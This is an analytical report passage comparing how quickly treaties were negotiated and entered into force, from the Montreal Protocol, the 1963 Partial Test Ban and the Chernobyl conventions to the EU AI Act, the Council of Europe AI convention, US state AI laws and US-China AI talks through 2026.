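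Developing countries could delay compliance by ten years, as long as their use per person stayed low. Most had stayed away from the talks. An Indian diplomat told Benedick early on, "Rich man's problem – rich man's solution." Industrialised countries accounted for about 90% of CFC consumption in 1987, so the delay mattered little at first. But if India and China had built large CFC industries in that time, they could have offset much of the reduction elsewhere.

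### London, 1990

By 1990 governments knew that the Montreal cuts were too small. Chlorine in the atmosphere was at about three parts per billion and rising. Scientists had concluded that it would have to fall to two parts, roughly the level of the early 1970s, before the Antarctic ozone could recover. Stabilising it would have made the hole permanent. In June the members met in London and replaced the 50% cut with a phase-out.

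| Chemicals | Montreal, 1987 | London, 1990 | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five original CFCs | 50% cut from mid-1998 | 50% cut by 1995, 85% by 1997, 100% by 2000 | Adjustment |
| Three halons | Freeze from 1992 | 50% cut by 1995, 100% by 2000, except for essential uses | Adjustment |
| Ten other CFCs | None | 100% cut by 2000 | Amendment |
| Carbon tetrachloride, a solvent and raw material | None | 100% cut by 2000 | Amendment |
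| Methyl chloroform, a solvent | None | 100% cut by 2005 | Amendment |

These dates applied to industrialised countries. The adjustments bound every member from March 1991, less than nine months after the meeting. The amendment needed ratifications and took effect in August 1992, more than two years after the meeting. Members used both methods again in Copenhagen in 1992, where they brought the phase-out of CFCs forward to 1996. By 2005 the list of controlled chemicals had grown from eight to more than ninety.

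The London meeting also created a fund to help poorer countries pay for the change. Industrialised countries promised $160 million for the first three years and another $80 million if China and India joined, which both had done by 1992. The fund still operates and received a record $965 million for 2024–2026, according to KT Press' *Kigali Climate Protocol Faces $1.7 Billion Funding Challenge and Unexplained Industrial Emissions* (2026). VietnamPlus' *Ozone protection cuts Vietnam’s emissions by 260 million tonnes of CO2* (2026) reports that members agreed on $695 million for 2027–2029, although the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, had estimated needs of at least $1.23 billion.

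Part of that money will go towards replacing hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which companies turned to in place of CFCs. HFCs do not harm ozone but are powerful greenhouse gases. In 2016 governments adopted the Kigali Amendment, which commits countries to cut HFC consumption by 80% by 2047.

### When the ozone layer will recover

Countries have now phased out more than 99% of the ozone-depleting substances that the treaty controls. The chemicals already in the air take decades to break down, and their concentrations peaked only around 2000. The World Meteorological Organization (WMO) and UNEP sponsor a scientific assessment every four years. WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* summarises the 2022 edition's projection that, if current policies continued, ozone would return to its 1980 level by about 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040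 elsewhere. According to NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026), the full 2026 edition is due at the end of the year.

Recent estimates for the Antarctic are somewhat later. ABC Audio's *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade* (2026), reporting on findings from NOAA and NASA, gives the 2070s, which would be about ninety years after the signing in Montreal.

The size of the ozone hole in a single year is a poor measure of progress. The 2025 hole was among the least severe in over two decades, according to WMO (2026), but the 2026 hole was the seventh largest since satellite monitoring began in 1979. The Ozone Secretariat, which administers the treaty, attributes the difference mainly to an unusually strong polar vortex, the ring of winds that traps cold air over Antarctica. Paul Newman, a longtime leader of NASA's ozone research, estimates that the 2026 hole would have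 been one to two million square miles larger if ozone-depleting chemicals were still at their peak levels.

A more lasting problem is that the treaty still lets companies make ozone-depleting substances as feedstocks (raw materials for other chemicals). Governments allowed this because they assumed that only about 0.5% would escape. Reimann, Western and colleagues (2026), in *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer*, conclude that industrial emissions are slowing the recovery. Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) puts the possible delay at up to a decade, including the effect of space debris.

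## Agreements reached within months: the 1963 test ban and the Chernobyl conventions

Governments have sometimes moved much faster than they did in the four precedents. In July 1963, American, British and Soviet negotiators agreed on the Partial Test Ban Treaty in ten days, and it was in force by October. In 1986, governments adopted two conventions on nuclear accidents five months after the Chernobyl explosion. These agreements are the strongest historical evidence against the view that a treaty needs a decade. But officials had been working on both subjects for years, and the negotiators left out most of what they could not settle quickly.

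### Ten days in Moscow

Calls for a test ban began in 1954, after an American hydrogen bomb test in the Pacific dropped fallout on inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat. India's prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, called for a halt to testing that April. The Soviet Union included a ban in a disarmament plan in May 1955, but Kimball and Boese (2003), in *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 50*, regard the offers of those years mainly as propaganda. The Soviet plan would also have closed all foreign military bases, which the United States could not accept while it was defending Western Europe. President Eisenhower endorsed a ban in 1957, on condition that inspectors could check it and countries also stopped making material for bombs.

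In the summer of 1958 an international conference of experts met for two months and concluded that a network of monitoring stations could verify a complete ban on nuclear tests, with an international organisation carrying out inspections where necessary. Formal talks opened that autumn, and the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain stopped testing for nearly three years. But the talks soon stalled over inspections. The Americans wanted them settled in the treaty, while the Soviet government wanted the treaty first and suspected that inspectors would spy. The talks collapsed after Soviet forces shot down an American U-2 spy plane in May 1960. They resumed in 1961, after Kennedy took office, and stalled on the same point.

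Underground tests caused most of the difficulty. An explosion in the atmosphere scatters radioactive debris that other countries can detect from far away. An underground explosion traps most of its debris in the rock, and in the 1960s its tremor could be hard to tell from a small earthquake, so the Americans wanted on-site inspections. In September 1961 Kennedy and Macmillan proposed banning only tests in the atmosphere, with no inspections. The Soviet government had just resumed testing and refused anything less than a complete ban. In August 1962 the American and British governments presented a draft in Geneva that covered the atmosphere, outer space and the sea. The four nuclear powers carried out 178 tests that year, a record.

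The Cuban missile crisis came in October 1962. On 19 December Khrushchev wrote to Kennedy that he would accept two or three inspections, but the Americans wanted more. In the spring he agreed to receive senior American and British envoys in Moscow. On 2 July 1963 he stopped insisting on a complete ban and said he would accept one that still allowed underground tests.

The envoys, Averell Harriman and Lord Hailsham, met Khrushchev on 15 July. He withdrew even his offer of two or three inspections, and compared American assurances about spying to a cat's promise to eat the mice in a room but not the bacon. Harriman saw no use in arguing, according to the US State Department's *Editorial Note* on the talks. The envoys said that their governments preferred a complete ban but would accept, as a first step, one that left out underground tests. Countries could detect the remaining kinds of test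 from abroad, so this ban needed no inspections, as the JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* explains. Inspections had been the main dispute for the previous five years.

A few days later Harriman still feared that the Soviet government would hold up the treaty to get a non-aggression pact, and he expected "some long arguments", according to the US State Department's *Telegram From the Embassy in the Soviet Union*. About a week later he had an agreed text. The three governments initialled it on 25 July and signed it on 5 August. The US Senate approved it by 80 votes to 19, and it entered into force on 10 October, less than three months after the envoys' first meeting with Khrushchev.

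The missile crisis only partly explains the treaty. It made both superpowers keen to ease tension, but its first result was Khrushchev's offer of inspections, which led nowhere. On 18 July Harriman cabled that Khrushchev's main concern was his quarrel with China. Harriman thought Khrushchev wanted as many countries as possible to join the ban so that China would be alone in refusing. That would help explain why Khrushchev accepted in 1963 roughly what he had refused in 1961. Both sides had also just finished a very large series of tests, which may have mattered.

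To reach agreement quickly, the negotiators gave up any limit on the weapons themselves. Kennedy won the support of his military chiefs by promising extensive underground tests and more money for the weapons laboratories. Testing continued underground for three decades, and Kimball and Boese think the treaty weakened public pressure for further agreements because it ended the most visible tests. France and China did not sign, and kept testing in the atmosphere until 1974 and 1980 respectively. The treaty did greatly reduce fallout, which was its main purpose. The historian Richard Rhodes, quoted by the American history site Nuclear Museum, says it did little to limit the superpowers' arms race but slowed the spread of nuclear weapons by making tests much more expensive.

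### The hotline

American and Soviet diplomats reached a smaller agreement even sooner after the crisis, to set up a direct teletype link between their capitals. During the crisis, messages between Kennedy and Khrushchev had taken hours to encode, send and translate. Khrushchev had his decision to withdraw the missiles read out on Moscow radio so that it would reach Washington faster. The two governments signed a memorandum establishing the link in Geneva on 20 June 1963, eight months after the crisis, and it was working by the end of August.

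The United States had already proposed faster communication between governments in the spring of 1962, as a safeguard against accidental war, and the crisis made the idea urgent. The memorandum needed no vote in the Senate. It did not oblige either leader to use the link, and neither side had to disclose or give up a weapon.

### Five months after Chernobyl

On 26 April 1986 an explosion destroyed a reactor at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine. The IAEA heard nothing official for two days, according to *Nuclear Power Safety*, a report by the US Congress's audit office (GAO). By then radiation had spread over much of Europe. On 21 May the IAEA's Board of Governors called for experts to draft two conventions, one on notifying other countries of an accident and the other on helping a country after an accident.

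Experts from 62 countries met in Vienna from 21 July to 15 August 1986. On 26 September a special session of the IAEA's General Conference adopted both conventions without a vote, and fifty countries signed them that day, according to the Los Angeles Times' *2 Pacts Approved to Handle Nuclear Accidents* (1986). The notification convention entered into force on 27 October, six months after the accident, and the assistance convention followed in February 1987.

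The conditions for entry into force saved a great deal of time. Each convention took effect thirty days after three states had consented to it, and a state could consent by signing, without a separate ratification. Three states did so for the notification convention on the first day of signing, according to the IAEA's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (1986). Argentina's expert thought the three-state threshold suspiciously low.

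Another IAEA convention took far longer. The agency issued recommendations on guarding nuclear material against theft in 1972, and governments turned them into a convention in 1979. That convention needed 21 ratifications and did not enter into force until February 1987, the same month as the assistance convention.

Chernobyl made governments more willing to sign conventions on nuclear emergencies. The United States had proposed one in 1981 and pressed for it until 1984, but many governments thought it would intrude on their own regulation of nuclear power, and some were content with non-binding guidelines. After Chernobyl, they could see that another country's failure to report an accident might endanger their own people. They also wanted to preserve the nuclear power industry. Hans Blix, the IAEA's director general, said there was "no mood of dismantling nuclear power", and delegates openly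 described the conventions as a way to restore public confidence in it.

### How much the experts had to write

The IAEA had been preparing for nuclear accidents since 1959, when it made a plan for sending help to member states. Watanabe's *Multilateral conventions* lists the agency's 1963 agreement with four Nordic countries, the model agreements it circulated in 1967, and several bilateral treaties in Europe from 1977. In June 1982 a group of experts recommended common rules. Another group wrote guidelines on assistance in April 1983, and the agency published them in January 1984. The IAEA's *Guidelines on Reportable Events, Integrated Planning and Information Exchange* (1985) covered notification.

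The Board told the drafters to build on both sets of guidelines, and IAEA staff prepared first drafts before the experts arrived. Parts of the assistance convention closely follow the 1984 guidelines. The article on the officials who send and receive requests for help has nearly the same wording in both texts, and both restrict what helpers may tell the public. The guidelines also recommended that countries draw up joint emergency plans in advance, which the convention does not require.

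The notification convention kept less of the earlier work. According to the minutes in the IAEA's *Measures to Strengthen International Co-operation in Nuclear Safety and Radiological Protection* (1986), Argentina's expert complained that the drafters had not carried over all the recommendations on which events to report and how neighbours should plan together, two of the three subjects in the guidelines' title. The earlier work supplied many of the mechanisms, but governments still had to negotiate when a country must notify others.

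The guidelines were only advisory, and they had not made the Soviet government report promptly in April 1986. An IAEA official told GAO that Soviet experts had taken little part in writing them, but the Los Angeles Times reported that the Soviet Union had helped to draft them. When a reporter asked what difference the new convention would have made, Blix answered that "there is a difference between guidelines and an obligation".

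### What the conventions left out

The obligation to notify other countries has a large gap. It applies when radiation has crossed or may cross a border and could be of "radiological safety significance" to another state. The convention does not define that phrase, and the government responsible for the accident is the first to judge whether the accident meets this test.

Italy, Switzerland and Austria wanted to require notification of any accident that led a government to take emergency measures to protect its own population. The Soviet Union would have found that rule hard to evade in April 1986, because it evacuated the town of Pripyat the day before it informed the IAEA. Under the adopted wording, it might still have excused the delay by saying, as Deputy Premier Boris Shcherbina did, that officials had not realised the contamination would leave the country.

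The US State Department defended the vague wording, arguing that a numerical threshold would require almost instant calculations from poor data and that a fixed definition might discourage prompt reporting. These are reasonable objections to a numerical threshold, but they do not apply to a rule based on whether a government has begun to evacuate people.

Nuclear weapons were the hardest subject. Most countries wanted the convention to cover every kind of accident. Until the day before the final meeting, the American expert had instructions to oppose any mention of weapons, even indirect. The compromise was a short article under which states "may" report other accidents, and all five recognised nuclear powers later declared that they would do so voluntarily. India's expert joined the consensus but said the texts had "congenital defects".

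The experts also put off the question of who should pay for the damage, although West European governments estimated their losses in the hundreds of millions of dollars. Neither convention makes reactors safer. Austria, Finland and West Germany proposed mandatory safety standards with inspections, but the United States and many others resisted them as an infringement of sovereignty.

The IAEA was also not immediately ready to carry out its new duties. In April 1987, when both conventions were in force, its officials had no detailed information on how the conventions would work or who would fund them. Its emergency unit had three people.

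### How much these agreements asked of governments

The agreements concluded within months asked much less of governments than the CWC did. The table sets them side by side.

| Agreement | What a member must do | What it may still do | How others can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hotline | Keep a communications link open | Build and test any weapon | Use the link |
| Notification convention | Report accidents that could affect other countries | Run its reactors as it sees fit | Measure radiation at home |
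| Assistance convention | Name a contact, list the help it could offer and answer requests | Refuse to help | No inspections |
| Test ban | Stop tests in the air, in space and under water | Test underground and build any number of weapons | Detect tests from abroad |
| CWC | Destroy its weapons and open its chemical industry to inspectors | Keep small amounts for research on protection | Inspect sites |

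The test ban was the most demanding of the fast agreements, since it stopped something that three governments had been doing on a large scale. But they could continue their weapons programmes by testing underground, and none of them had to admit foreign inspectors. A treaty that limits what states may build usually requires them to give something up, and it often covers work that outsiders cannot see. The negotiators of the Chemical Weapons Convention spent years on the problem of hidden work alone. An AI agreement about reporting accidents would resemble the 1986 conventions. A ban on training certain systems could be agreed as quickly as the test ban only if other countries could detect the training from outside.

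In both 1963 and 1986, governments already had proposals to choose from, but it took an international crisis to get them to agree. Khrushchev had refused an atmospheric ban in 1961, and the American attempt to get an accident convention had failed while the guidelines were being written. These cases support Leicht's advice to keep narrow proposals ready for a crisis. Chatham House, a London policy institute, also cites Chernobyl as a disaster that overcame political resistance to rules.

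These two successes don't show how often a crisis leads to an agreement, especially since they were chosen for their speed. The 1979 reactor accident at Three Mile Island alarmed the American public, but its effects stayed largely inside the United States and no convention followed. The U-2 incident stopped the test-ban talks. It is also impossible to separate the effect of the crisis from that of the preparation using these two cases, because both were present each time.

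These agreements also provide little evidence of how quickly governments would accept a demanding treaty after a crisis. The closest evidence is the comprehensive test ban, which the envoys in Moscow had said they preferred. It had the same negotiators and followed the same crisis, but it needed inspections that Khrushchev refused. Governments did not finish that treaty until 1996, and it has still not entered into force.

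## Laws, treaties and institutes for AI, 2019–2026

Officials began work on the first AI treaty in 2019, and the European Union proposed the first comprehensive AI law in 2021. By November 2026, the law was partly in operation and the treaty was still not in force. Testing institutes and company pledges came much faster, but most cannot compel anyone to do anything.

### The EU AI Act

The European Commission, which drafts the European Union's laws, proposed the AI Act on 21 April 2021. The Act sorts uses of AI by risk, banning a few, such as scoring citizens on their social behaviour, and setting duties for "high-risk" uses such as ranking job applicants or deciding who gets a loan. It needed approval from both the Council, where national governments vote, and the elected Parliament. The Council agreed its position in December 2022, Parliament agreed its own in June 2023, and the two reached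 a deal that December. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, three years and three months after the proposal.

Almost nothing changed for companies that day, because the duties start in stages. The last main stage is now set for August 2028, according to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*.

| Part of the Act | Original start | Start now | Years from proposal |
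|---|---|---|---|
| Bans on certain uses | February 2025 | Unchanged | 3.8 |
| Duties on makers of general-purpose models | August 2025 | Unchanged | 4.3 |
| Commission's power to enforce those duties | August 2026 | Unchanged | 5.3 |
| High-risk uses such as hiring and credit | August 2026 | December 2027 | 6.6 |
| High-risk AI inside regulated products such as medical devices | August 2027 | August 2028 | 7.3 |

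The table's rows on general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, matter most for transformative AI. The 2021 proposal had no rules for them. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, and in June 2023 Parliament included detailed duties for general-purpose models in its version of the Act. In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy tried to replace these duties with codes of conduct, which nearly caused the whole law to fail. The duties took a little over two years from Parliament's text to apply and a little over three to become enforceable. This was far quicker than the table suggests, and was possible because a bill was already moving through the legislature when the technology changed.

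Makers of the most capable models must test them, reduce serious risks, secure them against theft and report serious incidents. For the first year nobody could punish a company that ignored these duties. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents, examine models, order companies to restrict or withdraw them, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover. Makers of models on sale before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

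The high-risk duties were postponed because the technical standards that companies were supposed to follow were late and many countries had not appointed the authorities that would check compliance. On 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026), six days before the first of these duties would have started. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that the rules for uses such as hiring moved from August 2026 to December 2027. Sources differ on the original start date of the rules for regulated products. Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* gives August 2026, but the organisation's chart, the *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026), gives August 2027, which matches the 2024 law.

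The EU took 39 months to pass the AI Act and eight to postpone part of it. The members of the Montreal Protocol had also created a quick way to change their rules, but they used it to deepen their cuts in ozone-depleting chemicals. The Omnibus did tighten the Act in places. It bans AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent. *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, by the Slovenian regulator AKOS, gives 2 December 2026 as the start date. The Commission had not proposed these bans. Parliament and the Council added them during the 2026 negotiations, less than a year before they take effect. The Omnibus also widened the enforcement powers of the AI Office, the Commission's unit for AI, according to CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* (2026).

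### The Council of Europe's convention

The Council of Europe, which is separate from the EU, has 46 member states, oversees the European Convention on Human Rights, and lets non-European countries join many of its treaties. According to *The Council of Europe's Feasibility Study on AI*, the Council's ministers set up a committee on 11 September 2019 to study whether an AI treaty was feasible. The committee adopted its study in December 2020 and an outline of a treaty a year later. A second committee took over in January 2022 and received its mandate to negotiate that June.

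Hoxtell (2025) interviewed people involved for *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation* and found that European Commission officials had deliberately slowed the talks. The Commission did not want a treaty that conflicted with the unfinished AI Act, and it had no negotiating mandate from EU governments until November 2022. Serious talks lasted about a year, from spring 2023 to March 2024. Ministers adopted the text on 17 May, and it opened for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024, six days short of five years after the first committee was set up.

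The main dispute was over private companies. The EU wanted the treaty to cover them unless a state opted out. The United States would accept rules only for public bodies and contractors working for them, partly because Congress had passed no general AI law. Canada, Japan and Britain backed the American position, which largely prevailed. Each state chooses how to deal with the risks from private companies and must declare its choice when it joins. But American officials wanted the treaty to cover national security uses, so that governments such as China's could not join without accepting limits on them. The EU insisted on an exemption and got it.

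Companies seem to have concluded that the treaty would have little effect on them. Hoxtell notes that their attendance at plenary meetings fell considerably after the July 2023 draft came out.

The convention requires its members to apply their existing human-rights duties to AI. They must, for instance, assess risks and give people a way to challenge decisions that seriously affect them. Under the official commentary (Council of Europe, 2024), each government can decide whether its current laws are enough, and even non-binding guidance can count as a measure. The EU has declared that it will meet its obligations concerning companies by applying the AI Act.

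Joining would therefore change little in many countries, yet few have joined. According to LexBlog, the convention takes effect about three months after five signatories, including at least three Council of Europe member states, have ratified it. In October 2026 the Dutch Treaty Database listed 21 signatories and one ratification, by the EU (*Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*). The EU ratified on 15 May 2026, twenty months after signing (Council of Europe, 2026).

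The EU signed on behalf of its 27 countries, but it counts as one party and is not a member of the Council of Europe. Unless an EU country joins separately, the three required ratifications by member states must come from the fifteen non-EU members that have signed, including Britain, Norway, Switzerland and Ukraine. If four states ratified in December 2026, the convention would enter into force on 1 April 2027, seven and a half years after the first committee.

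The Hungarian business site Portfolio, in *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026), gives two reasons for the delay. Ratification needs parliamentary votes and legal reviews, and it would start the work of a conference of members that would interpret the convention and monitor how governments carry it out. A government that has signed can already claim credit for supporting the first binding AI treaty. Unlike the 1986 conventions on nuclear accidents, this one does not let a state become bound by signature alone, and governments were not under pressure from a disaster.

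### Institutes, state laws and promises

Britain built its AI Safety Institute in about six months. The government announced a taskforce on advanced models in April 2023 and, at the Bletchley Park summit that November, made it a permanent institute to test such models. The institute, renamed the AI Security Institute in February 2025, has no legal power to obtain models, so it depends on companies to grant access. The Labour government elected in July 2024 promised binding requirements for the most powerful models, but its September 2026 AI update listed no bill to create them.

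President Biden acted about as quickly. In October 2023 he signed an executive order that used an existing defence law to make companies report their largest training runs and the results of safety tests. The order needed no vote in Congress, and President Trump revoked it on his first day in office, less than fifteen months later.

American states have been slower than that but have produced laws that still stand:

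- **California.** The governor signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. Large developers of the most advanced models must publish their safety plans, report critical incidents to the state, usually within 15 days, and protect employees who raise concerns. Fines reach $1 million per violation.
- **New York.** The governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, and later amendments set its start at 1 January 2027. It has similar duties but gives companies 72 hours to report an incident. Fines reach $3 million for repeat violations.
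- **Illinois.** A law signed in August 2024 bars employers from using AI that discriminates in hiring or promotion and requires them to tell workers when they use it. It took effect on 1 January 2026. A separate ban on AI therapy took effect as soon as the governor signed it in August 2025.

California's law, SB 53, took 23 months counting from the first attempt, and a year counting from the introduction of the bill that passed. Senator Scott Wiener, who sponsored it, had introduced a stricter bill, SB 1047, in February 2024. That bill would have required developers to build in a way to shut their models down and exposed them to lawsuits from the state. The governor vetoed it and commissioned a report from experts that shaped SB 53, which was introduced in January 2025. He signed SB 53 exactly a year after the veto.

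None of these state laws lets officials order a company to withdraw a model because it is too dangerous, as the European Commission now can. Courts may also strike down some of them, since Trump ordered the Justice Department in December 2025 to challenge state AI laws.

The federal government has relied on companies' promises. On 29 September 2026 Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which the Associated Press described as an agreement to "self-police". The companies promised to maintain internal controls, hire an outside auditor and make a board committee responsible for safety. The accord is voluntary, so a company that breaks it risks embarrassment and perhaps Trump's anger, but no legal penalty.

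### Washington and Beijing

American and Chinese officials first met specifically to discuss AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024, six months after Biden and Xi Jinping had agreed to hold such talks. They issued no joint statement. The Americans raised China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese objected to American restrictions on their technology. In November 2024, at a summit in Lima, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans must keep control over any decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither meeting created a body or a procedure.

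The subject returned in 2026, when Trump and Xi met three times. Their negotiators discussed AI during trade consultations in September, shortly before the second meeting (China Daily, *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues*, 2026). At the White House on 25 September, the leaders agreed on a channel for warning each other about serious AI incidents (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026) and on a "Super Intelligence Dialogue". The Trump administration prefers "super intelligence" to "artificial intelligence". The dialogue was to meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026) and cover the technology's risks and benefits (Stan, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, 2026).

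According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that he expected the United States and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in command of them. He said they had agreed to establish the incident channel, which suggests it was not yet running. Nine days later Trump and Xi met for an hour in Shenzhen, on the sidelines of a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders.

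The meeting fell within the deadline, and Bessent had said it would advance the dialogue. Its reported result was an understanding about weapons. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports what Bessent said the next day. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes him more fully as saying that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions". It also quotes the Chinese news agency Xinhua, which reported only that Xi had called for the two countries to work together to keep AI under human control.

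This goes further than the 2024 statement, which covered only nuclear weapons. But "major" military action is undefined, and the agreement is known mainly from a television interview. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) claims that the leaders also agreed on minimum guardrails for AI safety. Neither government nor a larger news organisation has confirmed this, so it deserves little weight. As of 21 November, there seemed to be no report of a separate session between the two countries' AI officials or of a signed text.

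The leaders had an easier time with trade. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reports that a joint Board of Trade, set up after their May summit, held its first meeting on 13 November. The article also describes new friction over American limits on sales of advanced AI chips. The two leaders expected to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami.

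On the day of the Shenzhen meeting, Trump told the assembled leaders, "We oppose any form of globalist regulation", according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026). He conceded that the technology had "some bad elements" that needed careful management. Xi argued for safety coordination between the United States and China, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026), and China has pressed for a new world body on AI cooperation since July 2025. The American position leaves room for a warning channel and understandings between leaders, but very little for a treaty with inspectors.

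In August 2025 the United Nations General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI and a yearly Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel can issue reports and the Dialogue is a forum for governments, but neither can make binding rules.

### Months, years and not yet begun

The table shows the time from the first official step towards each measure to the date it started working or will start. For the convention, this period runs to November 2026.

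| Measure | First step | Working from | Months | What it can compel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK institute | Taskforce, April 2023 | November 2023 | 6 | Nothing |
| California's SB 53 | Bill, January 2025 | January 2026 | 12 | Safety plans, incident reports |
| New York's RAISE Act | Bill, March 2025 | January 2027 | 22 | Safety plans, incident reports |
| Illinois hiring law | Bill, February 2023 | January 2026 | 34 | Notice to workers, no discrimination |
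| EU powers over general-purpose models | Proposal, April 2021 | August 2026 | 63 | Documents, tests, withdrawal of a model |
| EU duties for high-risk uses | Proposal, April 2021 | December 2027 | 79 | Risk controls, records, human oversight |
| Council of Europe convention | Committee, September 2019 | Not in force | 86 | Nothing yet |

Measures that needed no legislature took months, and state laws, which mostly require companies to disclose information, took one to three years. The strongest power in the table took more than five years. Strength and delay are only loosely correlated, though. The convention requires less than the AI Act does and is taking longer, while the EU's ban on certain image generators will have taken less than a year. The time needed also depends on who has to agree. One state legislature can finish a bill in a single session, whereas the convention's negotiators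 had to wait for the EU to settle its own law and are now waiting for more national governments to ratify.

Researchers have drafted treaties that would limit how powerful an AI system a company or government may build, but nobody seems to have opened formal negotiations on one, or on an international body that could inspect the work. By November 2026 the American and Chinese governments, whose consent such a treaty would need, had been in contact about AI for thirty months and had agreed only to warn each other of accidents and keep humans involved in military decisions.

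## What set the pace in these cases

Diplomats negotiated the Montreal Protocol in nine months and the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) in twelve years. But the science behind the protocol was already twelve years old when its talks opened, so the length of the talks is a poor guide to how long a treaty takes. The table gives the main dates for seven treaties. Formal talks begin when delegates start to bargain over a text, and verification begins when inspectors, or instruments in other countries, can first check compliance.

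| Treaty | First official proposal | Formal talks | Agreed text | Entry into force | First working verification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA Statute | December 1953 | February 1956 | October 1956 | July 1957 | 1962, at one research reactor |
| NPT | October 1958 | August 1965 | June 1968 | March 1970 | From 1972; West Germany in 1977 |
| CWC | 1968 | 1980 | September 1992 | April 1997 | June 1997 |
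| Montreal Protocol | 1983 | December 1986 | September 1987 | January 1989 | No inspectors; members report their own figures |
| Partial Test Ban Treaty | April 1954 | Autumn 1958 | July 1963 | October 1963 | At once, from abroad |
| Nuclear accident notification | 1981 | July 1986 | September 1986 | October 1986 | No inspectors |
| Council of Europe AI convention | September 2019 | June 2022 | May 2024 | Not by November 2026 | None yet |

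Some of the starting points are debatable. Counting the IAEA from the Baruch Plan of 1946 would add seven and a half years, and 1968 is only the year in which chemical weapons joined the Geneva agenda. With these dates, the intervals in years are:

| Treaty | Proposal to talks | Talks to text | Text to force | Force to first checks | Proposal to force |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA Statute | 2.2 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 5 | 3.6 |
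| NPT | 6.8 | 2.8 | 1.7 | 2–7 | 11.4 |
| CWC | 12 | 12 | 4.7 | 0.1 | 29 |
| Montreal Protocol | 3–4 | 0.8 | 1.3 | – | 5–6 |
| Partial Test Ban Treaty | 4.5 | 4.7 | 0.2 | 0 | 9.5 |
| Nuclear accident notification | 5 | 0.2 | 0.1 | – | 5 |
| AI convention | 2.8 | 1.9 | 2.5 so far | – | 7.2 so far |

The talks were seldom the longest stage. The median times were four and a half years for talks to open, about two years for the talks themselves, and a little over one year from text to entry into force. The NPT took more than eleven years from Ireland's first proposal to entry into force, but only about three of those years passed between the first superpower drafts and signature. Only the CWC and test-ban talks lasted longer than three years, and in both, delegates were stuck on inspections.

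### Waiting and working

Some of the work would have taken years even if every government had been willing. Negotiators took about seven years, from Sweden's proposal in 1985 to the 1992 treaty text, to settle how to inspect ordinary chemical factories. Staff in The Hague then spent four years writing procedures and training inspectors. Between 1967 and 1971, experts worked out how to track nuclear material through a whole country and turned the method into a model agreement. Scientists spent a decade turning Molina and Rowland's theory into an assessment that opposing governments would accept.

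These figures are not minimums. Part of the four years in The Hague, for example, was a wait for the 65th ratification.

The rest of the time was spent waiting for governments to want an agreement. For seventeen of the CWC's twenty-nine years, until Sweden's proposal, they argued mostly about whether to allow foreign inspectors at all. For the NPT, the wait took between two-fifths and two-thirds of the time, depending on whether Ireland's three years of persuasion count as waiting. The American proposal for a nuclear accident convention made no progress between 1981 and 1986. Most of the technical work could have overlapped with the waiting but started only when it was nearly over, which made the whole process longer.

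Coe and Vaynman (2020) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that the main obstacle to arms control is monitoring, because inspectors must see enough to show that a state is complying but not so much that they endanger its security. If that is right, some of what looks like political reluctance is an unsolved technical problem, and a less revealing way to check compliance would shorten the wait for a treaty. The test ban fits this explanation well, since the dispute over inspections arose from the difficulty of identifying small underground tests.

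Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* argues that both sides must be open to an agreement, at least in principle, before anyone can seriously consider how to enforce it. The CWC negotiations support this view. In 1987 the Soviet government accepted challenge inspections with no right of refusal, a stricter rule than Britain's 1986 compromise. It did so because of political change in Moscow, and a better inspection procedure would probably not have persuaded it in 1980.

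### Crises and new leaders

The period just after a serious crisis can be unusually good for arms control, according to VCDNP (2025), a Vienna research centre on disarmament. It gives 1963 and the mid-1980s as examples, and argues that adversaries at such times want to steady their relationship quickly and look for something constructive to do together.

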